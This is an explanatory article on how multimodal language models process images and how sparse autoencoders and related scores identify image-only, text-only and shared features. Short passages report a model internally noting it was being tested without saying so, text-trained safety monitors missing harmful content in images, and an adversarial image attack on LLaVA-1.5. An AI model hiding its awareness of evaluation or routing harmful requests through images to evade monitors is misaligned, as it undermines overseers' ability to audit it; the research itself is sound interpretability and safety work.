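# Modality-specific features in multimodal language models

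## How images enter a language model and how its features are found

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes sound, alongside text. Each kind of input is called a modality. A user can photograph a rash, ask about it in text and get a text answer. Researchers look inside these models for features, which are internal patterns that represent properties of the input, such as "dog", "French" or "blue". Many features respond to a concept in more than one modality, so a picture of a dog and the word "dog" activate the same feature. Others respond only to images or only to text. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how images enter the model and what the tools for finding features can and cannot establish.

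### The path of a photograph

A multimodal language model begins processing an image by cutting it into square patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained their models on patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes 256 patches.

A vision encoder, a neural network that handles only images, then turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its layers combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the legs and the sand around it. These vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model and lie in a different space from its own vectors. A small trained network called the projector converts each one into a vector of the right length, called a visual token.

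Text takes a shorter route. The model splits the question "What animal is this?" into words and pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table of word embeddings. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the combined input as one sequence, with the visual tokens p placed beside the word embeddings e:

[p₁, p₂, …, p₂₅₆, e₁, e₂, …]

The language backbone, the language model inside the multimodal model, then runs the visual tokens and word embeddings through the same layers. Attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, lets the words of the question pick up information from the image patches. At the end of the sequence, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, chooses one, appends it and repeats until it has written "A dog". Unlike a word embedding, which is always a row of a fixed table, a visual token can be any point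 in the embedding space.

Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows this plan with some refinements. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector merges each two-by-two square of encoder outputs into a single visual token. The first stage of training updates only the projector. Later training updates the projector, the encoder and the language model together, on about two trillion tokens.

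During training the model sees an image with a caption, or with a question and its answer, and has to predict the text. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image)

where the sum runs over the words y of the caption or answer. No term in it scores the visual tokens. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, measured what images contribute under such a loss. They trained models in pairs: one model saw the images, while its twin received the same blank vector in place of every patch. Without the images, the loss on text that accompanied pictures came out roughly 3 to 8 percent higher, depending on the amount of computation. The loss on text-only documents hardly moved. So training shapes a visual token only through its effect on the text that comes after it, and a token can make a caption easier to predict without looking anything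 like a word.

*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes one exception, Chameleon, a model from Meta that converts images into discrete symbols and applies ordinary language modelling to the mixed stream of image and text symbols. Such a model learns to predict the image symbols as well as the text.

### Three designs

The most common design, described above, places visual tokens in the input sequence. Another design keeps images out of the sequence and feeds visual information into the language model at every layer or every few layers, often through extra attention blocks in which text tokens attend to the image vectors. Native multimodal models usually place image vectors in the input sequence too, but they are trained on text and images together from the start, rather than built by joining a trained encoder to a trained language model.

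Native models differ in how much of the encoder they keep. According to Brown and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's vision encoder from scratch together with the language model. Google's Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling pass patches to the backbone without a separate encoder, though Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one again. Terminology also varies. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses "late fusion" for joining parts that are already trained and "early fusion" for joint training, and classifies Llama 4 and Gemini as early fusion. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) adds a "mid-fusion" class between the two.

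The design affects what an investigator will find. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained the input-sequence design and two layer-by-layer designs on identical data. In a half-billion-parameter model with visual tokens in the sequence, image and text representations started apart and merged in the last layers. In both layer-by-layer versions they stayed apart at every depth, which is less surprising given that the image vectors in those versions never pass through the language model's layers. Still, a claim about how separate images and text are needs to name the design it applies to. Some models mix designs. Qwen3-VL, for example, puts visual tokens in the sequence and adds further visual features at its first three layers.

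### Contrastive encoders

Most vision encoders arrive with a training history of their own. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks: one turns a whole image into a single vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of matched image–caption pairs and computes a similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. It then sets a kind of multiple-choice test, in which the probability that caption j belongs to image i is

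exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

with a learned constant τ that controls how sharply the scores separate. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right caption, averaged with the same quantity for the reverse test, which matches captions to images. Encoders of this type are contrastive, because training pulls matched pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. SigLIP, a Google relative of CLIP, scores each pair separately but has the same aim.

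Many models that write text contain contrastive encoders. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL first goes through CLIP-style training, then trains jointly with the projector and the language model. Researchers have also studied CLIP itself heavily, and much of the evidence on modality-specific features comes from it. This includes early work on the modality gap, the distance between the regions that image and text representations occupy.

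Results from CLIP may not hold for generative models. CLIP compares images with captions and doesn't generate text, so its loss acts directly on the image vector. A generative model's loss is computed on text and affects the image representations only indirectly. CLIP also compresses each image into one vector for comparison with a caption, so its training does little to preserve details that captions leave out. A generative model keeps hundreds of visual tokens and may have to answer a question about any of them.

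### Hidden states and directions

Each layer of the language backbone updates the vector that represents a token. The updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The patch that shows the dog's ear has one hidden state after layer 1, another after layer 2, and so on to the last layer.

A hidden state typically contains a few thousand numbers, and one number seldom means much by itself. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. If the unit vector d is the direction for "dog" and h is a hidden state, the dot product h·d measures how strongly "dog" is present in h. Since vectors add, one hidden state can hold "dog", "running" and "wet" at once.

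To compare two vectors without regard to their length, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The hidden states for "dog" and "puppy" should score higher than those for "dog" and "invoice". A high score shows that two hidden states are similar, but not whether the model uses that similarity.

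### Tools for reading hidden states

Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn one. It turns a hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction and b is a constant vector. In the common form that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, set out, training minimises

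‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z)

averaged over many hidden states. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features. The list z is from twice to more than a hundred times as long as the hidden state, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). Applied to the beach photograph, an SAE might rewrite one patch as a sum of "dog", "fur" and "motion". Researchers can then check which inputs activate each feature, and so compute its modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images.

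An SAE's training objective does not ensure that the features it finds are the ones the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE can split one concept over several features, or let a specialised feature take over part of a broader one, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing. If an SAE trained on a multimodal model has one "dog" feature for pictures and another for words, the division may come from the model or from the SAE.

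The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the language model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and reads off the most probable words. On a patch of the beach photograph, it might return "dog". Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, warn that the results are sensible only in the later layers, where hidden states already resemble the model's output. Meaningless words from an early layer are therefore weak evidence that the patch holds nothing meaningful.

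Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the hidden states of words in about three million image captions, and had a language model judge whether the nearest matches fit the image patch. Across 15 models, the matches were judged to fit for 68 percent of visual tokens, compared with 24 percent when the descriptions came from the logit lens. On pictures of printed words, the logit lens tended to return a plausible next word instead of the printed one. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they found affects the models' answers.

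To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance and trains a simple classifier to detect it from the model's hidden states, for example whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can read. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned to detect something else. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, note that a probe for harmful content may only learn to spot weapons. Probe accuracy can also rise without improving the multimodal model. When Brown and colleagues pretrained a contrastive encoder for longer, a probe's accuracy at naming objects rose from 80.4 to 84.4 percent, but the multimodal models built on these encoders answered questions about images best after the shortest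 pretraining.

### From present to used

To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and watch the output. Ablation removes part of the model's activity by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average. If ablating a supposed "dog" feature stops the model from naming dogs but not cats, the feature contributes to naming dogs. Suharitdamrong and colleagues ablated the finest spatial detail in the hidden states of visual tokens. Models with visual tokens in the input sequence got much worse at reading text and charts, while their answers to general-knowledge questions changed little.

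Steering adds a direction d to the activation h instead of removing it, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. In an example from *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), editing features on the relevant patches changes the caption "A running dog" to "A running cat". Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output, but it doesn't quite show that the model ordinarily relies on that direction.

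Interventions can also mislead. An ablated feature may look useless because another part of the model compensates for its loss. Replacing a hidden state with an SAE's edited reconstruction discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded difference between the edited and original features, D(z′ − z), to the original hidden state. They also describe a case in which an edit changed the answer by activating a previously dormant pathway. Interventions are still much better evidence than probes that a model uses a feature, provided that the researcher runs controls, such as edits of the same size in other directions.

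A multimodal model may not use all the visual information it receives, and what it uses depends on the task and conditions. Qwen3-VL receives visual information at several entry points. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph, such as a bus from red to blue, and supplied the new version at only some of these points. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, recolouring the object in the input sequence changed 65 to 74 percent of the answers about its colour, while recolouring it only in the features added at later layers changed none. In the older DeepStack model, which introduced this arrangement, the later features determined most answers. Qwen3-VL's later features also gained influence on synthetic images when the researchers washed out the colours in the main input.

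### What tools built on text may miss

These methods are useful in practice because developers have begun to inspect a model's internals as well as its answers before they release it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates hidden states into readable sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The tool was trained on hidden states that the model produced while processing text.

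A tool of this kind can work on images only to the extent that images and text share features, and they appear to share them only partly. Venhoff and colleagues applied SAEs trained on text to visual tokens and found that the SAEs fit poorly in the early layers and improved only around layer 18 of 26. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that SAEs retrained on image tokens drift further from the language model's original features than SAEs retrained on text tokens. The paper then uses the text-token SAEs, which is sensible for its purpose but leaves the image tokens unexamined.

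*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that in one Llama model, the layers that separate harmful from harmless text requests fail to do so when the harmful content is in an image. Li and colleagues looked for neurons that drive refusals and found a small, distinct group for text but no comparable group for images. A monitor based on the text mechanism may therefore detect little of the same harmful content in images, and how much it misses depends on which features images and text do not share.

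## What makes a feature specific to one modality

Researchers use "modality-specific" for at least four properties of a feature. The feature may activate only on images or only on text. Its direction may lie along the modality direction, which runs from the average text representation to the average image representation. It may affect what a model does with only one of the two kinds of input. Or its content may have no natural counterpart in the other modality, such as the grammar of a hypothetical sentence, which a photograph can't show.

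A feature can have one of these properties and lack another. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found a feature in SigLIP that activates on captions about blue things, such as a blue park bench or a blue motorcycle. It is a text feature in use but not in content, because blue things are easy to photograph. Another SigLIP feature is a text feature in both use and content, because it activates on captions that contain guesses and opinions, with words like "maybe", "probably" and "should".

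### Which inputs activate a feature

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four models that place images and captions in one space: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The first three are encoders of the contrastive family, while AIMv2 learned by generating its training data piece by piece. The SAEs learned from 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions in COCO, a standard collection. Each had 4,096 features, of which only about five could be active on any one input. For every feature i, Papadimitriou and colleagues then computed

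modality score = E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

where zᵢ is the strength of the feature and E is its average over images or over captions. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both do equally.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Weighting each feature by its use made the pattern stronger. Nearly all of the activation came from features that respond to a single modality, which is surprising because training makes the models' representations of matching images and captions more similar.

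Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether these features activate on only one modality because they mostly encode whether the input is an image or a caption. They used each feature's direction as a classifier, projecting images and captions onto it and measuring how well the resulting values separated the two. An accuracy of 100 percent means that the direction separates the modalities completely, and 50 percent means that it is at right angles to the "modality subspace", their term for everything that separates the modalities. Some of the most heavily used features were excellent classifiers, but many others were close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though they activated on only one modality.

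### How a threshold makes a feature look single-modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trace this mismatch to how an SAE works. The SAE computes a pre-activation for each feature, a raw measure of how well the input matches that feature. It then keeps the few largest values and sets the rest to zero. The modality score is based only on the values the SAE keeps.

Suppose a "giraffe" feature has a pre-activation of 1.1 on pictures of giraffes and 0.9 on captions about giraffes. Its score from these raw values is 1.1 / (1.1 + 0.9) = 0.55, so the feature is shared almost equally between images and text. If the SAE keeps only values above 1.0, the captions contribute nothing and the score becomes 1.1 / (1.1 + 0) = 1. The feature now looks like a pure image feature, although its direction has not changed. With a cut-off of 0.8, the score would still be 0.55.

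A very slight tilt is enough to produce such a difference. Images and captions occupy separate regions of the space, so a simple model writes a giraffe picture as s·c + a·m and a giraffe caption as s·c − a·m. Here c is the direction of the shared content, m is the modality direction, at right angles to c, and a is half the distance between the two regions. The pre-activation of a feature with direction d is then

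s(d·c) + a(d·m) for the picture, and s(d·c) − a(d·m) for the caption.

Setting s(d·c) = 1, a = 1 and d·m = 0.1 gives the values 1.1 and 0.9. A cosine similarity of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so a feature almost at right angles to the modality direction can still get a score of 1.

The effect is stronger in practice because real pre-activations vary from input to input and the cut-off is strict. With five of 4,096 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about one input in 800. For example, a feature's pre-activations might follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for images and −0.5 for captions. Guessing the modality from the sign of the pre-activation would be right only 69 percent of the time. But if the SAE keeps only values above 3, 96 percent of the inputs that activate the feature will be images.

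Papadimitriou and colleagues support this account with a plot of one feature. Its pre-activations overlap heavily for images and captions, but only those from one modality pass the cut-off. This example makes the mechanism credible, but it can't show how many of the single-modality features owe their scores to it.

### Pairs of features that connect the modalities

If an image feature and a text feature represent much the same thing, a score computed for each feature alone will miss the connection. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore also score pairs. The bridge score of features i and j is

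Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption)] × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the average runs over matching images and captions. The first factor is large when feature i tends to be active on an image while feature j is active on its caption. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions. Two features that are often active together but point at right angles to each other get a bridge score of 0.

One SigLIP feature activates on pictures of many disorganised things and is an image feature by its modality score. Its strongest bridges are to text features for captions about a large group of vases, a line of briefcases and a line of elephants. The pictures and captions have few objects in common, so the link seems to rest on the idea of "several". However, the first factor of the bridge score doesn't correct for how common the features are, so two features that are active on many inputs can score highly without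 sharing a meaning.

In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) stress that a bridge score describes a pair of features, so it cannot show whether either feature works in both modalities on its own. Their own measure checks whether the images and captions that activate a single feature are similar. A feature that does not activate on both images and captions scores 0.

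### Different SAEs give different answers

If the single-modality pattern comes partly from the SAE, a different SAE trained on the same embeddings should change it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that chooses features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. Given a picture of a zebra, it tends to choose image-specific features first and a shared "zebra" feature later. Its modality scores on the same four models were more balanced than those of standard SAEs.

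Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, added to this type of SAE a small training term that rewards similar feature strengths for an image and its caption. They applied it to six contrastive encoders. In the smaller CLIP model, the SAE described the embeddings about equally well with and without the term, explaining 84 and 86 percent of the variation respectively, but the term changed which features connected the modalities. Without it, pairs that included a feature active in both modalities had a third of the total bridge score of pairs made up of single-modality features. With it, they had more than four times the single-modality total. In an ordinary SAE that keeps the k strongest features, they had about twice that total, so choosing features one at a time did not by itself give the more shared description on this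 measure.

A training term that rewards shared features might create false ones, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known features. When a shared concept had one direction for both modalities, the SAE without the term learned false single-modality features, and its activations matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The SAE with the term reached 0.52. When the directions differed between modalities, both versions reached about 0.8, so the term did not produce false shared features there. These results show that an SAE can split a shared feature in two, but not that this has happened in CLIP. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that one concept in CLIP can have different directions for images and for text. This difference can also cause an SAE to activate separate features for the two, an effect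 known as modality split.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli also attribute modality-specific features partly to how SAEs are trained. When they added a training term that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same features, more features became active in both modalities. The same happened with music and its descriptions. They also prove that whenever a fully split set of features can describe a collection of matched pairs, so can a set with some overlap. But the set in their theorem has one extra feature for every pair, so the proof is little evidence about whether a compact shared set exists.

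Dhimoïla and colleagues call a feature unimodal or bimodal according to which inputs activate it, and modality-specific or cross-modal according to the information it carries. Unlike the original modality score, theirs squares the activations before comparing them, so the giraffe feature, with raw values of 1.1 and 0.9, would score 0.60 instead of 0.55. They count a feature as unimodal if its score is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and report that the exact cut-off matters little because most scores lie near 0, 0.5 or 1.

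### The Modality Dominance Score

A researcher can also do without an SAE. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, scored the individual dimensions of CLIP's embeddings, treating each of the 1,024 dimensions as a feature. For M matching pairs, the Modality Dominance Score of dimension d is

R(d) = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ(d)| / (|xᵢ(d)| + |yᵢ(d)|)

where xᵢ(d) is the value of that dimension for the i-th image and yᵢ(d) its value for the caption. No value has to pass a threshold, so the giraffe problem does not arise.

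The Modality Dominance Score and the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues can differ on the same data. The Modality Dominance Score computes the image's share of the total for each image-text pair and then averages the shares, while the modality score averages the values for each modality first and then computes the share. Suppose a dimension has a value of 9 for the image and 1 for the text in one pair, and 1 for the image and 3 for the text in another. The image's shares are 0.9 and 0.25, so the Modality Dominance Score is about 0.58. The modality score is 10/14, or about 0.71.

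Yan and colleagues sort the dimensions into three classes by comparing each score with the mean. Dimensions more than one standard deviation above the mean are image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it are text-dominant, and those in between are cross-modal. They picked two features at random from each class and looked at the images and captions that activated them most:

| Class | Feature | Images | Captions |
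|---|---|---|---|
| Image-dominant | 647 | Repeated patterns and textures | Some mention patterns, others are unrelated |
| Image-dominant | 667 | Water and scenes in blue | Some mention snow or winter |
| Text-dominant | 34 | Couples and people in red | Affectionate couples |
| Text-dominant | 242 | No clear pattern | Strong emotion, with words such as "terrifying" |
| Cross-modal | 6 | People doing things, often outdoors | The same, with much sport |
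| Cross-modal | 47 | Outdoor scenery | The same |

The class boundaries are relative to the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and CLIP's scores lean towards images. If the mean were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.05, a dimension with a score of 0.54 would count as text-dominant even though images supplied more than half of its activation. The label also doesn't determine what kind of content a feature represents. Feature 34 is text-dominant, but it represents a couple hugging on a bench, which is easy to photograph.

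### Effects on behaviour

None of these scores measures whether a feature matters to the model for only one modality. Yan and colleagues tested this by setting groups of dimensions to zero and training a simple classifier on the rest. Removing the 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on images from 77.6 to 75.0 percent, while removing 426 random dimensions lowered it to 75.7. On text, removing the 554 text-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy from 71.3 to 68.3 percent, compared with 69.3 for random ones. Removing the dominant dimensions lowered accuracy more in both cases, as expected, but only by a percentage point or less. The test also left only 44 of the 1,024 dimensions as cross-modal, although the paper elsewhere describes that class as the majority.

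In a more telling experiment, Yan and colleagues altered a harmless landscape picture until its embedding resembled that of an image with a harmful request written on it. LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, then gave a harmful answer in 73 percent of attempts. Next they adjusted the picture so that one group of the embedding's dimensions matched those of a friendly image. The attack still succeeded 63 percent of the time when that group was image-dominant and 54 percent when it was random, but only 25 percent when it was text-dominant. The text-dominant dimensions therefore had the largest effect on how the model responded to the image. This is less surprising because the hidden content was a written sentence, but it shows that text-dominant features can still affect how a model responds to images.

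They saw something similar when they edited the embedding that guides Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator. The prompt asked for an animal, and the reference was a photograph of a horse. Copying text-dominant dimensions from the photograph made the result look more like a horse, while copying image-dominant dimensions transferred the background and a fur-like texture. They judged the results by eye, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

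Dhimoïla and colleagues removed every unimodal feature that their SAE had found and measured how often they could still match an image with its own caption, in either direction, among 256 candidates. On the web images used to train the SAEs, the smaller CLIP model's accuracy fell from 88 to 76 percent, and the other five models lost two points or less. On COCO, all six models lost between 3 and 10 points. They describe the removal as harmless, which fits the results on web images better than those on COCO. At least some features that activate on one modality seem to help match it with the other.

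A feature can also carry information without affecting the answer. When Du and colleagues changed a bus's colour only in Qwen3-VL's later visual features, the model's answer did not change.

### Content without a counterpart

Judging a feature's content takes more interpretation, because no formula decides whether an image has a counterpart in words. Dhimoïla and colleagues found an image-only feature for badly cropped pictures and a text-only feature for name-dropping, and both seem tied to their modality. Whether captions normally express the content is a better test than whether language can, since anyone can write "this picture is badly cropped". By this test, texture is also specific to images, because a caption could describe the weave of a carpet but hardly ever does.

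Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most and decide what they have in common. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a CLIP feature that activates on outdoor pictures with vintage film colouring and rounded edges. The pictures share a look but no obvious subject, so the feature is a good candidate for being specific to images in content as well as in use. However, another observer might label it "old photographs" and find plenty of text that fits that label.

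### Stability across training runs

An SAE starts from random numbers, so its features could differ from one training run to the next. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random starts, and paired the features of any two runs to maximize their average cosine similarity. The average was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 among the 512 features that carried about 99 percent of the activation. The common features stood for things like "red" or "two women", and the less stable ones included rare but sensible features, such as one for yaks.

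They also trained SAEs on seven mixtures of data, ranging from five images per caption to five captions per image. SAEs trained mostly on images learned more image features, and those trained mostly on captions learned more text features. A statement such as "most of this model's features are visual" may therefore reflect the SAE's training data as much as the model. The most-used features again stayed much the same across all seven mixtures, but the evidence is weaker than it was for random starts, because it consists of two-dimensional maps that look alike, with no measure of similarity.

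Weighting features by how much they are used is therefore safer than counting them. However, stability across runs is limited evidence, because all of these SAEs cut off weak activations in the same way. A shared feature that leans slightly towards images could appear to be an image feature in every run.

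## Concepts stored separately for images and for text

A photograph of a baseball game and a caption about one often activate different SAE features. An SAE with a strict threshold can cause this modality split even when the concept has a single direction, in which case a better SAE should remove it. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the split to the encoder, which they argue often gives a concept one direction in images and another in text. They call this cross-modal feature heterogeneity. If they are right, someone who searches images using the text direction for "weapon" may miss some images of weapons, however good the SAE is.

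### One concept, two directions

Lee and colleagues write an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption as sums over n concepts:

x = Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σᵢ zᵢψᵢ

The weight zᵢ is the strength of concept i, and most weights are zero. The unit vector φᵢ is the concept's direction in images, and ψᵢ is its direction in text. Both sums use the same weights, as if the caption mentioned everything in the picture with the same emphasis. In this model, φᵢ and ψᵢ can differ.

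Nobody can observe these directions, so Lee and colleagues estimated them. They trained one SAE on image embeddings from COCO and another on caption embeddings, each with 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at a time. Because each SAE was trained on only one modality, training could not merge or split a concept across the two. They then ran both SAEs on matching image-caption pairs and computed the correlation between the strengths of every image feature and every text feature. A high correlation suggests that two features stand for the same concept. Finally, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two features' directions. Identical directions have a distance of 0.

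One image feature and one text feature both responded to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67. The distance between them was 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair of features for "policeman" had a distance of 0.50. In CLIP and three related encoders, more strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer, but even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more did not cluster near a distance of zero. Larger versions of the four encoders showed the same pattern.

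The test has two weaknesses. First, correlation picks out features that occur together, but these may not have the same meaning. An image feature for the look of a baseball field and a text feature for the word "baseball" would correlate strongly. Second, the directions are estimates, and SAEs trained on identical data can learn different ones. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their SAEs, only the most used features matched closely. A distance of 0.42 could therefore be a real difference or partly noise, depending on how well the SAEs had learned the baseball features. Training both SAEs on images and repeating the procedure would show how much of the distance is noise, but Lee and colleagues report no such baseline.

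### Why an SAE splits the concept

Suppose that baseball really does have two directions, φ and ψ, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. An SAE with enough features can give each direction its own feature and reconstruct both exactly. A single shared feature would have to compromise. The best compromise lies halfway between the two directions, and it leaves an error of

(1 − φ·ψ) / 2 = (1 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.21

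in each modality. In other words, 21 percent of the concept's squared length goes missing. An ordinary SAE's loss penalises that error and contains no reward for keeping a concept together, so two features win. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for very sparse concepts: if an SAE has at least 2n features for n concepts, it minimises the main part of its loss by giving every image direction and every text direction a separate feature.

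With fewer than 2n features, the SAE has to merge some directions. If the concepts are equally strong, it tends to merge directions separated by small angles, whatever they mean. For example, the text direction for baseball might be 30 degrees from the text direction for softball and 55 degrees from the image direction for baseball. The SAE would then do better to merge the two text directions. A small SAE can therefore split fewer concepts by modality but merge different concepts more often. Large SAEs can also have too few usable features, because many of their features never activate.

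Lee and colleagues tested this on synthetic embeddings with known directions. When the image and text directions were close but distinct, an SAE trained on both modalities often merged the two directions and made larger errors than two separate SAEs with the same total number of features. The single SAE did better when the directions were identical.

The same trade-off applies to SAEs with a training term that rewards shared features. In a simplified case with one concept, Lee and colleagues analysed the term that Dhimoïla and colleagues use. The SAE keeps two features as long as the weight on the term is below

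2(1 − φ·ψ) / (1 + φ·ψ)

and above that value it switches to the halfway direction. For baseball the switch comes at 0.53. The term does not make the two directions more alike. It only makes the SAE accept a worse reconstruction in exchange for a shared feature.

Lee and colleagues instead propose keeping the two SAEs separate and renumbering the text features afterwards, so that each has the same number as a highly correlated image feature. They tested this on CLIP by using the feature strengths to find the right caption for a COCO image. The renumbered SAEs ranked the right caption first 16.0 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for a single SAE trained on both modalities. Adding Kaushik and colleagues' training term to the single SAE raised its accuracy to 7.1 percent but also raised its reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105, in line with the predicted trade-off. Dhimoïla and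 colleagues' term changed the error very little and lowered accuracy to 4.7 percent. This was not a full test of their method, however, because Lee and colleagues added the term to an SAE that keeps only the strongest features, while Dhimoïla and colleagues had used a different kind of SAE.

### SAEs that find more shared features

That different kind is the matching-pursuit SAE, the one from *From Flat to Hierarchical* that chooses features one at a time. If r is the part of the embedding not yet explained, and d is the feature direction that fits r best, each step is

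r ← r − (r·d)d

A small example shows why this could produce more shared features. Suppose c is the direction for baseball and m is the modality direction, at right angles to c. The photograph is c + 1.2m and the caption is c − 1.2m. If the SAE has a separate feature for each of m, −m and c, the first step removes 1.2m from the photograph and −1.2m from the caption. This leaves c in both cases, so the next step selects the same baseball feature. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes this kind of explanation for its more balanced modality scores, but does not test it separately.

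Matching pursuit does not always find more sharing than an ordinary SAE. In the smaller CLIP model, it found less by bridge scores unless Dhimoïla and colleagues added their training term. They repeated the comparison with eight times as many features and 50 active at a time instead of 20. The ratio of the total bridge score for pairs with a shared feature to the total for single-modality pairs was then 1.13 for plain matching pursuit, 2.69 with the training term, and 2.71 for an SAE that simply keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. How much sharing an SAE finds therefore depends on its size and settings as well as its type.

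Dhimoïla and colleagues base their training term on what they call the Iso-Energy assumption. The energy of a feature is its average squared activation, and the assumption is that a truly shared feature has the same energy in both modalities:

E[zᵢ(image)²] = E[zᵢ(text)²]

Their aligned SAE, which combines matching pursuit with the training term, encourages this only indirectly, through the cosine similarity between the feature strengths of an image and its caption. The weight on the term has to be about 0.0001. Much smaller values have almost no effect, while values above 0.001 produce features that are active on every input, which satisfy the term without representing anything. The method assumes that captions mention what their images show. This is reasonable for "giraffe", since people usually mention a giraffe when describing a picture of one, but less convincing for "sky", which is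 visible in many photographs whose captions don't mention it.

In the aligned SAE, most features responded to both modalities with moderate energy. A few single-modality features had very high energy and behaved like labels for "image" or "text". When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all the single-modality features, the modality gap nearly disappeared, and image and caption embeddings mixed together. Shifting the embeddings so that the image and caption averages matched left the two groups clearly apart, so the gap is more than a constant offset, at least in these encoders.

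Dhimoïla and colleagues also conclude that shared features carry the entire alignment between images and captions, but their figures only support the claim that these features carry most of it. In the aligned SAE, pairs of single-modality features supplied about 19 percent of the total bridge score in the smaller CLIP model and about 40 percent in SigLIP2. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy on COCO when those single-modality features are removed.

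A test with edited embeddings gives better evidence that the shared features work in both modalities. One can try to turn the embedding of a ruby picture into that of a sapphire picture by adding the embedding of the text "is not red but blue". The result usually lies far from any real image's embedding, because the text embedding also contains text-only features. Dhimoïla and colleagues tried such edits on a collection of fashion photographs, adding only the shared features of the text. A score measuring how much the results differed from real images fell from 0.97 to 0.77 in CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP2, and the target image was no harder to find.

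None of this refutes Lee and colleagues, because a concept can have both a shared feature and different directions for images and text. For example, if the image direction for baseball is c + u and the text direction is c + v, an SAE can use a shared feature for c and single-modality features for u and v.

### Two directions, or one direction and an offset

The main alternative to two directions is one direction plus an offset, meaning that the encoder adds the same vector a·m to every image and subtracts it from every caption. An SAE could make this look like two directions. If k features are active, all with strength s, the SAE can divide the offset among them:

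s(c₁ + … + cₖ) + a·m = s[(c₁ + t·m) + … + (cₖ + t·m)], where t = a / (ks)

Every concept now leans towards m in images and away from m in captions.

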